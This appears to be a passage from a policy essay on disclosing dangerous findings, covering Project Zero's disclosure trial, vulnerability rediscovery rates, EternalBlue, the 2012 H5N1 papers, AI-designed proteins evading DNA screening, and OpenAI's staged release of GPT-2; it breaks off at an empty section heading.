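In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws before anyone had fixed them (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but withholds all technical details. The announcement is meant for companies that build other firms' components into their products. Phone makers, for example, may take months to pass a chip designer's patch on to their customers, and with early notice they know to ask for it. Willis denies that this helps attackers, since everyone already knows that complex software has flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security,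 2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about it. AI may make such notices more useful to attackers, because someone with a model that can search a whole component cheaply needs little more than the component's name.

The trial is close to what Thompson asked of governments, because it keeps only the details of each flaw secret and lets outsiders check whether people follow the rule. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were still unpatched after the deadline. Five were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and two of those had gone 231 days without a fix. This is a poor record for Google's phone business, but publishing it is good evidence that the team applies its rule evenly. The team also hoped that the trial would make it easier to track how long patches take to reach people's devices, but the list has been less useful for that, because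 it gives the date on which a patch first protected a user's device as "unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws that vendors had fixed.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it. This rediscovery can happen quickly. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the web relied on, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company independently found it within days of each other in 2014. Similarly, two AI laboratories separately found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026.

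In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. The collection covered 2002 to 2016, and its exploits targeted zero-days, which are flaws with no public patch. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of these flaws; over 90 days, they found and disclosed less than 1%. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaws behind them became public.

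In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. More than one party had independently reported 12.7% of the flaws. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year, and the security news site Naked Security repeated that range. They later lowered it, partly because Google's automated testing software had generated some of the Chrome duplicates. They had also suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They removed this estimate from the revision, conceding that nobody outside the government knows enough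 about the flaws it holds.

Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw in a private stockpile becomes public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often two people report the same flaw to a vendor before a patch comes out. Expert exploit builders may look in different places and use different techniques from people hunting for flaws to report, which would explain some of the gap between the studies' results. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government secrecy worry most about this case.

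Small yearly rates of rediscovery add up. If others have a 15% chance of finding a flaw each year, the chance that they find it within three years is about 39%, because the chance that they miss it in all three is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. The other rates give very different results.

| Yearly rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of rediscovery within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart's stockpile | 16% |
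| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 33% |
| 15% | Low end of their first version | 39% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 52% |

This arithmetic assumes the risk is the same every year, which is unlikely. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. A flaw that survives the first month is probably harder to find than most, so the three-year figures based on Herr and colleagues' rates are probably too high. RAND's rate may be too low for a newly found flaw, because it covers a whole stockpile, including flaws that had already lasted for years. A quarter of the exploits in RAND's data survived no longer than about 18 months.

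People also disagree about what a low rediscovery rate would justify. Ablon and Bogart set out the case for stockpiling flaws. If software contains many flaws, disclosing one protects users only modestly, because attackers can find another. If flaws are rare and hard to find, an adversary is unlikely to find the same one. The opposing argument is that even a small chance of rediscovery is too much when the harm could be severe. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was as high as his team had found, governments should keep fewer flaws or face closer scrutiny.

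All these figures predate AI models that search for flaws. Herr and colleagues observed that when a search tool is widely available, criminals are more likely to find the same flaws as defenders. If several developers' models have similar skills and people use them to search the same popular programs, rediscovery will probably become more common, and flaws will stay secret for less time.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

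Knowledge of a flaw can also be stolen, which rediscovery rates do not measure. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and that it was an exceptionally good source of intelligence. They also said some staff had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft.

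The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting it, had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14. On May 12, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June, different attackers used EternalBlue to help spread NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars in damage.

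Critics of stockpiling have a strong case here, since the NSA withheld a flaw that endangered hospitals in an allied country and then failed to secure it. But a patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and most victims had not installed it. Disclosure five years earlier would have given them much more time to install it, though some machines would probably have remained unpatched.

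The dates also pose a problem for coordinated disclosure. Project Zero's policy would have made the technical details public on April 13, a day before the Shadow Brokers acted. Project Zero would have published a description and perhaps some demonstration code, which is less useful to criminals than a finished exploit. But a month was not long enough for many hospitals to install the patch.

### How the US government decides

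American agencies that find or acquire a software flaw are supposed to submit it to a board under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The board's members come from the intelligence agencies, law enforcement and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. They consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or criminal investigations. The board then decides whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret, and each year it reviews the flaws it has kept.

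The White House published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. They favour disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding reason to keep a flaw secret, but agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can prevent the government from disclosing flaws it has acquired. The published rules satisfy part of Thompson's test, but citizens can't tell whether the government chooses well. Herr and colleagues complained in 2017 that the public knew little about the number or types of flaws the government held. According to a later official report, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but the report did not include the number they kept.

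In *After the Flood*, Michael Daniel (2026), who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Barack Obama's White House, argues that the process needs to change because of the number of flaws AI is about to uncover. More discoveries would give the board more cases to judge, and keeping each flaw secret would be riskier because others would be more likely to find it too.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

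The same surge in reports will test coordinated disclosure. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%. A 90-day deadline suits a vendor that receives a few reports a month, but if a volunteer project receives hundreds, many flaws could become public before anyone has had time to fix them.

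Developers and governments have started to adapt to flaws found by AI. OpenAI has a five-stage plan for handling them, based on experience with the programming language PHP. The plan lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. The US government's Gold Eagle programme is meant to coordinate how such flaws are handled nationally. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts called the government's promises about the programme overblown but said it could help organisations decide what to patch first. The difficulty is the number of flaws, since an ordinary software flaw found by a model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos still has a vendor who can fix it.

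The comparison fails when the danger lies in the model itself. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its text generator GPT-2 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, rejected the analogy, pointing out that no vendor could fix the problem of convincing fake news and that OpenAI had given no date for full publication. EFF also argued that waiting would not reduce the risk at all, because powerful institutions would reproduce the research while the public remained ignorant of it. This last argument seems too strong, since people can use a delay to build detectors or learn to be more suspicious. But these preparations have no clear end and no single organisation is responsible for finishing them, so a deadline would not put pressure on anyone.

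Some weaknesses in AI systems resemble software flaws. If someone finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards, the company that runs it can update the safeguards for every user at once, though not in model weights that people have already downloaded. A general capability, such as the ability to find software flaws, is harder to deal with. Even if a developer reports every flaw its model finds and vendors patch them all, anyone with access to the model can still use it to look for more.

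## The 2012 bird flu papers and the 2025 protein design study

Software vendors can patch flaws in their products, but often nobody can do the same for a dangerous finding in biology. Biologists have therefore tried to publish their findings while withholding the details needed to repeat the work. The US government tried this with two bird flu papers in 2011 but gave up within five months. A Microsoft-led team succeeded in 2025 with a study of AI-designed proteins, largely because its problem was easier.

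### The request to cut two papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Two research groups studied whether the virus could ever spread easily between mammals, and both made laboratory versions that did. This was an important warning for health authorities, because nobody had known whether this was possible. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

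The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. On November 30, 2011, it asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations from Fouchier's paper. He had already discussed the work at a conference that September, according to the journal editor's statement in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*.

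The government announced the board's recommendation on December 20 in a statement that appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the record of a workshop on the dispute. The journals could print the general conclusions, and the government would build a secure system for giving the details to people with a legitimate need. The recommendation was not binding, so the authors and editors could have refused.

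The board was unanimous, though its members admitted that they could not easily judge who might want to misuse the research or whether they could. They gave more weight to the size of the possible harm, a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 influenza. The board's chair, Paul Keim, called the worst cases "just enormous" in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The board also feared that the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, according to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. More laboratories would mean more chances of an accidental release, even if every reader had good intentions.

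Fouchier's team disagreed with the recommendation but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The virologist Vincent Racaniello wanted full publication. Zimmer (2011), in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, quoted his view that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem. A list of approved readers would tend to exclude them and favour established laboratories.

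### Why selective sharing failed

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the studies and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security and discussed how selective sharing could work. Somebody would have to decide who qualified to receive the details, get them to laboratories around the world and prevent leaks. No system for this existed, and the participants saw no way to build one quickly under so many countries' laws.

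Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the removed details. If so, redaction would have done least to stop the most skilled attackers, while delaying the health laboratories that wanted the details. The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers and preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

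Restricting the papers also raised a problem of fairness, because American officials might decide whether scientists in a country that had supplied viruses could read the results. Influenza researchers depend on virus samples from the countries where outbreaks happen. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, WHO's member states agreed that countries would provide viruses and recipients would share the benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their samples through WHO's network before this agreement.

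WHO warned on December 30 that the research must not undermine the agreement. Patexia's *Research on altered H5N1 virus uncensored* names Indonesia as a country that might have shared fewer samples if the papers had been published censored. This is a weak source for a prediction about one government, but the American board came to share the general worry about sample sharing.

### The board reverses itself

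The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that health officials could use the findings to monitor outbreaks. They also feared that withholding the papers would make the United States appear to be hiding information of value to public health, and that other countries would cooperate less as a result.

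The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data would enable misuse immediately. They expected little benefit soon, because the existing surveillance system was unlikely to detect a dangerous strain before it had spread. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, and 18 experts who had read the full text could not agree on either.

Outsiders were less able to judge, because the board had also relied on unpublished data about outbreaks and a classified briefing. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported that one board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, had complained in a leaked letter that the meeting's agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research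 and organised the meeting, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), an NIH official replied that Osterholm had misunderstood some of the facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

The public also had not received a clear account of the danger. *Science versus Spin* traces what its title page calls miscommunication by Fouchier and other scientists. The researchers could have shared the risk information, describing plainly how dangerous the modified viruses were, without publishing the methods.

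The US government accepted the board's new advice on April 20. At the time, the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). According to the National Academies timeline, Kawaoka's paper was published on May 2 and Fouchier's on June 22, about five and seven months after the board's first request.

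On January 20, 2012, 39 influenza scientists also announced a 60-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible, The Scientist reported in *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*. The pause lasted a year, and the 40 researchers who ended it wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries" (quoted by Cossins in *Bird Flu Research to Resume*). A pause limits how much dangerous knowledge is produced, whereas redaction starts when reviewers, colleagues and perhaps a conference audience already know some of it. The board similarly urged the government to identify such problems early in a project instead of waiting for a finished manuscript, and a federal policy of March 29 introduced regular reviews of research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

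### A quiet repair to DNA screening

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which check who the customer is and use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that publicly available AI tools for designing proteins could disguise a known toxin from this software. Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of the redesigned versions, and their screening missed them. The researchers worked only on computers, so they could predict but not confirm that some of the designs would be toxic.

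The group had to choose whom to tell. In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, a scientist at a company that makes screening software, argued that it was pointless to keep the secret from anyone with the skill to repeat the experiment within hours, but he saw no reason to share it with everyone else. The group also informed a few trusted contacts in government and modelled its work on the emergency teams that handle newly found software flaws.

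In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then tested the fix on 72 toxins and viral proteins to see whether it worked more widely. Around July 2024, it gave the details to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations, many of them competitors, that develops shared screening practices. The team published a first account, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024 and the full study in *Science* on October 2, 2025.

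Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, compared the screening programs before and after the update. They tested more than 75,000 designs, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Before the update, results varied greatly between programs, and some flagged hardly any of the designs most likely to work. The updated programs flagged many more but still missed a small fraction. Even a 1% miss rate would let through 750 of 75,000 designs, though some might be harmless.

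The repair may not last. One outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which proteins that do not yet exist could be dangerous would be a significant challenge. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, wants the study repeated every six months because the AI tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out.

### How tiered access to the data works

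The team fixed the first problem in about two weeks but, by Wittmann's account, spent a year and a half to two years deciding what to publish. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full transparency so that others could check and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. The reviewers at *Science* asked for some of the details the team had left out.

The authors settled this by estimating the marginal risk of each item, publishing those that would not make an attacker's work easier than public tools already did. The *Science* paper therefore contains much that the 2024 version had omitted. Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, says that people working on responsible protein design found the study more convincing than earlier warnings because it included data. Withholding too much can therefore leave defenders unconvinced that a danger is real.

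The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls the remaining material. It sorts the material into three tiers, each of which would be more useful to an attacker than the last: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening caught, and the software. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that successful applicants sign an agreement not to pass the material on. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft funds the scheme with an endowment.

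These rules settle most of the questions that the 2012 WHO meeting could not. They don't solve the problem of leaks, because IBBIS can use an agreement to hold someone responsible for sharing a file but cannot get the file back. They may also disadvantage the unknown scientists whom Racaniello wanted to reach. Alexanian says that applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they lack one, and that the committee looks for reasons to exclude people instead of making them prove they belong. Data on requests, refusals and waiting times would show whether this happens in practice.

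Others want to apply the method more widely. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access to the AI tools themselves, and a separate proposal would restrict some of the pathogen data used to train them. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how such restrictions would have worked early in the pandemic. A researcher repeating a published study can wait for a committee's decision, but someone developing a test or vaccine during an outbreak may not have time.

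### Who decided and who could object

In 2012 a public body gave the advice, and its members could dissent openly. The researchers in effect appealed by revising their papers and presenting them again, and WHO let countries with H5N1 outbreaks argue their side. The process was disorderly, and the American and Dutch governments acted separately, but critics knew which decision to oppose.

The protein researchers consulted governments and biosecurity organisations but kept the decision largely to themselves. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply, which is a clearer right of appeal than anyone had in 2012. But IBBIS also handles the appeals. Its technical lead, Alexanian, co-wrote the study, and Microsoft funds the programme, so a reviewer with no connection to IBBIS or Microsoft would make the process more credible.

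### What defenders and the public learned, and when

The protein team got its software patch to the screening companies that needed it. The bird flu researchers had no equivalent patch to send, and their findings mattered to health and veterinary laboratories in many countries. By the time IBBIS began handling requests for the restricted protein data, the screening companies already had the patch, so the people waiting for data were mostly researchers who wanted to check or improve the work. The scheme has therefore not been tested on the hardest problem of 2012, which was getting secret details quickly to defenders around the world.

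The software patch also helps only when companies screen their orders. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in the United States, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

The public learned of the bird flu redactions within three weeks of the request to *Science* and could follow the argument from then on. Microsoft's team kept the screening weakness secret for over a year. Pozen would call this a deep secret, since people other than those who knew had no reason to suspect it existed. The DNA companies among them could not ask for help or object to the delay, although those using the major screening systems may have received the first fix without knowing why it mattered.

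The team had good reason to stay silent at first, because even a vague announcement could have prompted people to test the screening. That reason weakened as the fixes spread. Microsoft says it waited until protective measures were "in place and widely adopted", which the team itself had to judge. Project Zero's 90-day rule leaves less to the finder's discretion. A similar deadline, with extensions that the team had to justify to an outside body, would have given the companies and the public some protection against indefinite delay.

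## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

The protein researchers kept quiet while screening companies repaired their software, but there was no such repair for the danger OpenAI tried to delay in 2019. On February 14, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write paragraphs of fairly convincing text, and declined to publish the full version because people might misuse it. No leading AI developer had withheld a language model because of its potential danger before.

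### Four versions in nine months

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company released a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and automate spam. The model still made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half of its samples were reasonable.

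In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it also began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security.

| Date in 2019 | Version published | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% |

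(OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the smaller versions.)

OpenAI knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss such models' effects on society. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Each stage was also a test for misuse. If people had misused the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI could have withheld the full one, and it said in August that it might. Unlike Project Zero, OpenAI set no deadline and kept the decision to itself.

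### What OpenAI found during the delay

OpenAI described the results in short posts that accompanied the releases and in a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which it published in August 2019 and revised in November.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version, released in May, scored 6.07 out of 10. The 774-million-parameter version, released in August, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. This argument from marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, since the full model scored 0.19 points above the August version but 0.84 above the May version. A developer that releases a model in steps can make every step look minor by comparing each version only with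 the previous one.

In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

GPT-2's output was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. That means 84% of the posts it flagged would be human-written, compared with 9% at 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI published its detector to help researchers, while admitting that this would also help people evade it.

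To see what extremists could do with GPT-2, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on material from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got it to write propaganda for each. But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. It saw some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because misuse can go unnoticed when the text is hard to detect. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

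### Students rebuild the model

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that copying the model would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. He could not decide whether OpenAI was right. The delay gave people some time to prepare, but he thought the most likely abuser was a foreign power running a disinformation campaign, which could easily afford $100,000. Many of the people who might have built defences could not afford that much.

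Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made the first attempt to publish a full-size copy of GPT-2. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on it, and a Google research programme gave him most of the computing power free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) said he would release the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He then changed his mind. OpenAI had helped him test the copy, and it was much worse than the original. On one standard test its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 109, against 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy explained in his *Addendum* that even a poor copy might save someone else much of the cost of building a good one.

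In August, Brown University master's students Gokaslan and Cohen, with colleagues, reported in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained a full-size model with about $50,000 worth of computing provided by Google. Neither student had worked on language models before. Their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried, and they published its weights more than two months before OpenAI published its own. They argued that anyone determined to misuse such a model could already build one, and that defenders needed the model because language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

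By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Staged release therefore kept a full-size model from the public for about six months. The delay lasted that long partly because the AI company Hugging Face, the start-up AI21 Labs, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington cooperated by holding back their larger models too.

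### The charge of hype

Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called GPT-2 good but ordinary work. He expected any of dozens of laboratories to match it within a month or two, so he saw nothing to gain from withholding it. He was right that others could reproduce it, though a public copy took longer than he predicted.

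Others saw the decision as a publicity stunt. In posts collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing replication. Mark Riedl, another researcher, called it a "win-win-win" that let the company make good work look more important, prevent others from checking it and talk about saving the world.

In its announcement, OpenAI said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" to withhold the full model, and it never called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". The press was less careful. In their headlines, Wired called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public" and the Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The Next Web explained that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, which is normal practice but meant that the stories all appeared at once.

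OpenAI still deserves some of the blame for the coverage. As EFF pointed out, the company let a few journalists try the full model before academics could, and it published a list of possible misuses instead of a proper risk assessment. This criticism holds however dangerous GPT-2 was, because independent researchers had no way to check. OpenAI could have published a fuller assessment without releasing the weights.

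### Slower research and the Photoshop argument

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, worried that withholding GPT-2 could harm science. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), he argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on one another's code and models instead of starting from scratch. If OpenAI stopped sharing, others might stop too.

Zhang also argued that secrecy was the wrong defence against this kind of technology. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture, he reasoned, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout. He wanted the public to learn what text generators could do as soon as possible, but would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

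A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The Photoshop comparison also works better for a single forged article than for floods of spam or fake reviews, which can do harm even when readers know they exist. People who become suspicious of everything they read will also reject some true reports. Zhang's request for a date is harder to answer, because setting one would have preserved most of the delay and met part of EFF's objection to the comparison with coordinated disclosure.

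### A rehearsal for more dangerous models

OpenAI's main defence of the staged release was that the AI field needed practice. Larger language models already existed when it published the full model in November, so the last stage of the delay had protected almost nobody. The company said it had kept to its plan to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded in its report that both staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating. The drawbacks were minor, the main one being that researchers waited nine months for one model.

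Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, explain why people who agreed about GPT-2 could still disagree about withholding it. Some expected much more dangerous systems soon and wanted rules in place before they arrived. Others thought such systems were far off, so the rules would be a burden with little benefit. People also disagreed about whether restriction would work and whether misuse was a greater risk than leaving control of AI to a few wealthy groups. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought established institutions could ease the worry about concentrated control by stopping laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

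In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, held a dinner at which researchers played the review board of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish risky inventions. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the 20 researchers surveyed afterwards split into three groups. One favoured openness in almost all cases, another was willing to consider review before publication, and the third wanted sharing within trusted circles. They did agree that if the field was going to restrict research, it should have common rules rather than leave each organisation to invent its own, as OpenAI had done a month earlier.

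Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* was still proposing the institutions that such rules would need, including a neutral board to choose who gets early access during a staged release. When the developer chooses, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 partners, testers may fear losing their access if they report something unflattering.

Staged release also requires a developer to secure what it has not yet released. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before offering the weights for download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights leaked 12 days later.

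### How commentators remembered GPT-2 in 2026

A warning that proves premature may lead people to discount the next one. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was good at finding software flaws, and commentators immediately brought up GPT-2. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, wrote that the industry had come full circle. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* describes a Reddit thread where people asked whether the excitement was just marketing and cited GPT-2 as a precedent. After Anthropic added safeguards and put Mythos on general sale, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused the company of playing the media "like a fiddle" and asked whether anyone remembered 2019.

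The comparison was somewhat fair to Anthropic, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another of its leaders, Jack Clark, helped write the GPT-2 announcement. But The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argued that, although the industry had "rolled its eyes" in 2019, this time there was real evidence of danger in the thousands of software flaws found. This writer, at least, still found the new alarm credible despite the earlier one.

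The Decoder also wrote that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", repeating the headline instead of the company's own hedged statement. Batteux and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty about a vaccine protected trust when bad news followed. OpenAI also admitted uncertainty, but this could protect trust only among people who heard about it.

Nobody measured how the staged release of GPT-2 affected public trust. The people who brought it up in 2026 follow AI closely, and most of the public may never have heard of it. Any loss of trust was probably concentrated among journalists and researchers, which could still matter because other people rely on them to judge whether a new warning is serious.

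Clark has since said that well-founded predictions of AI risk do come true at some point, but that people like him have "a poor record" of judging their timing, scale and severity (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

### GPT-4 and mixed motives

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not offer the weights of another language model for download until 2025. It also began to say less about how its models worked. It had published GPT-2's size and design in 2019, but its GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, omitted both, along with details of the hardware, training data and training method. The report cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for the omissions.

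People suspected a commercial motive in 2019, when OpenAI had no chatbot to sell. By 2023 it was selling subscriptions to ChatGPT, and a full description of GPT-4 would have helped its rivals catch up. Both of its reasons for withholding one may have been sincere, but the decision also helped OpenAI make money, so it is weak evidence of concern for safety.

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to care mainly about safety or profit. If withholding loses money, perhaps 90% of safety-minded developers would do it and only 10% of profit-minded ones. Seeing the developer withhold something should then raise the observer's confidence that it is safety-minded from 50% to 90%. If withholding also protects the developer's lead, perhaps 80% of profit-minded developers would do it too, and that confidence should rise only to 53%.

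OpenAI cited both safety and competition for withholding the whole list of details, so outsiders could not tell what it would have published if it had had no competitors. It could have made its safety reason easier to judge by saying which details it was withholding for safety.

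## Models with downloadable weights, from Llama to DeepSeek and gpt-oss

While OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4 to itself, Meta gave its models away. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its language model Llama to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. In July it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Chinese companies also began publishing strong models, and in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best model OpenAI was selling. OpenAI returned to open weights that August with gpt-oss.

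### What publishing weights allows and what it rules out

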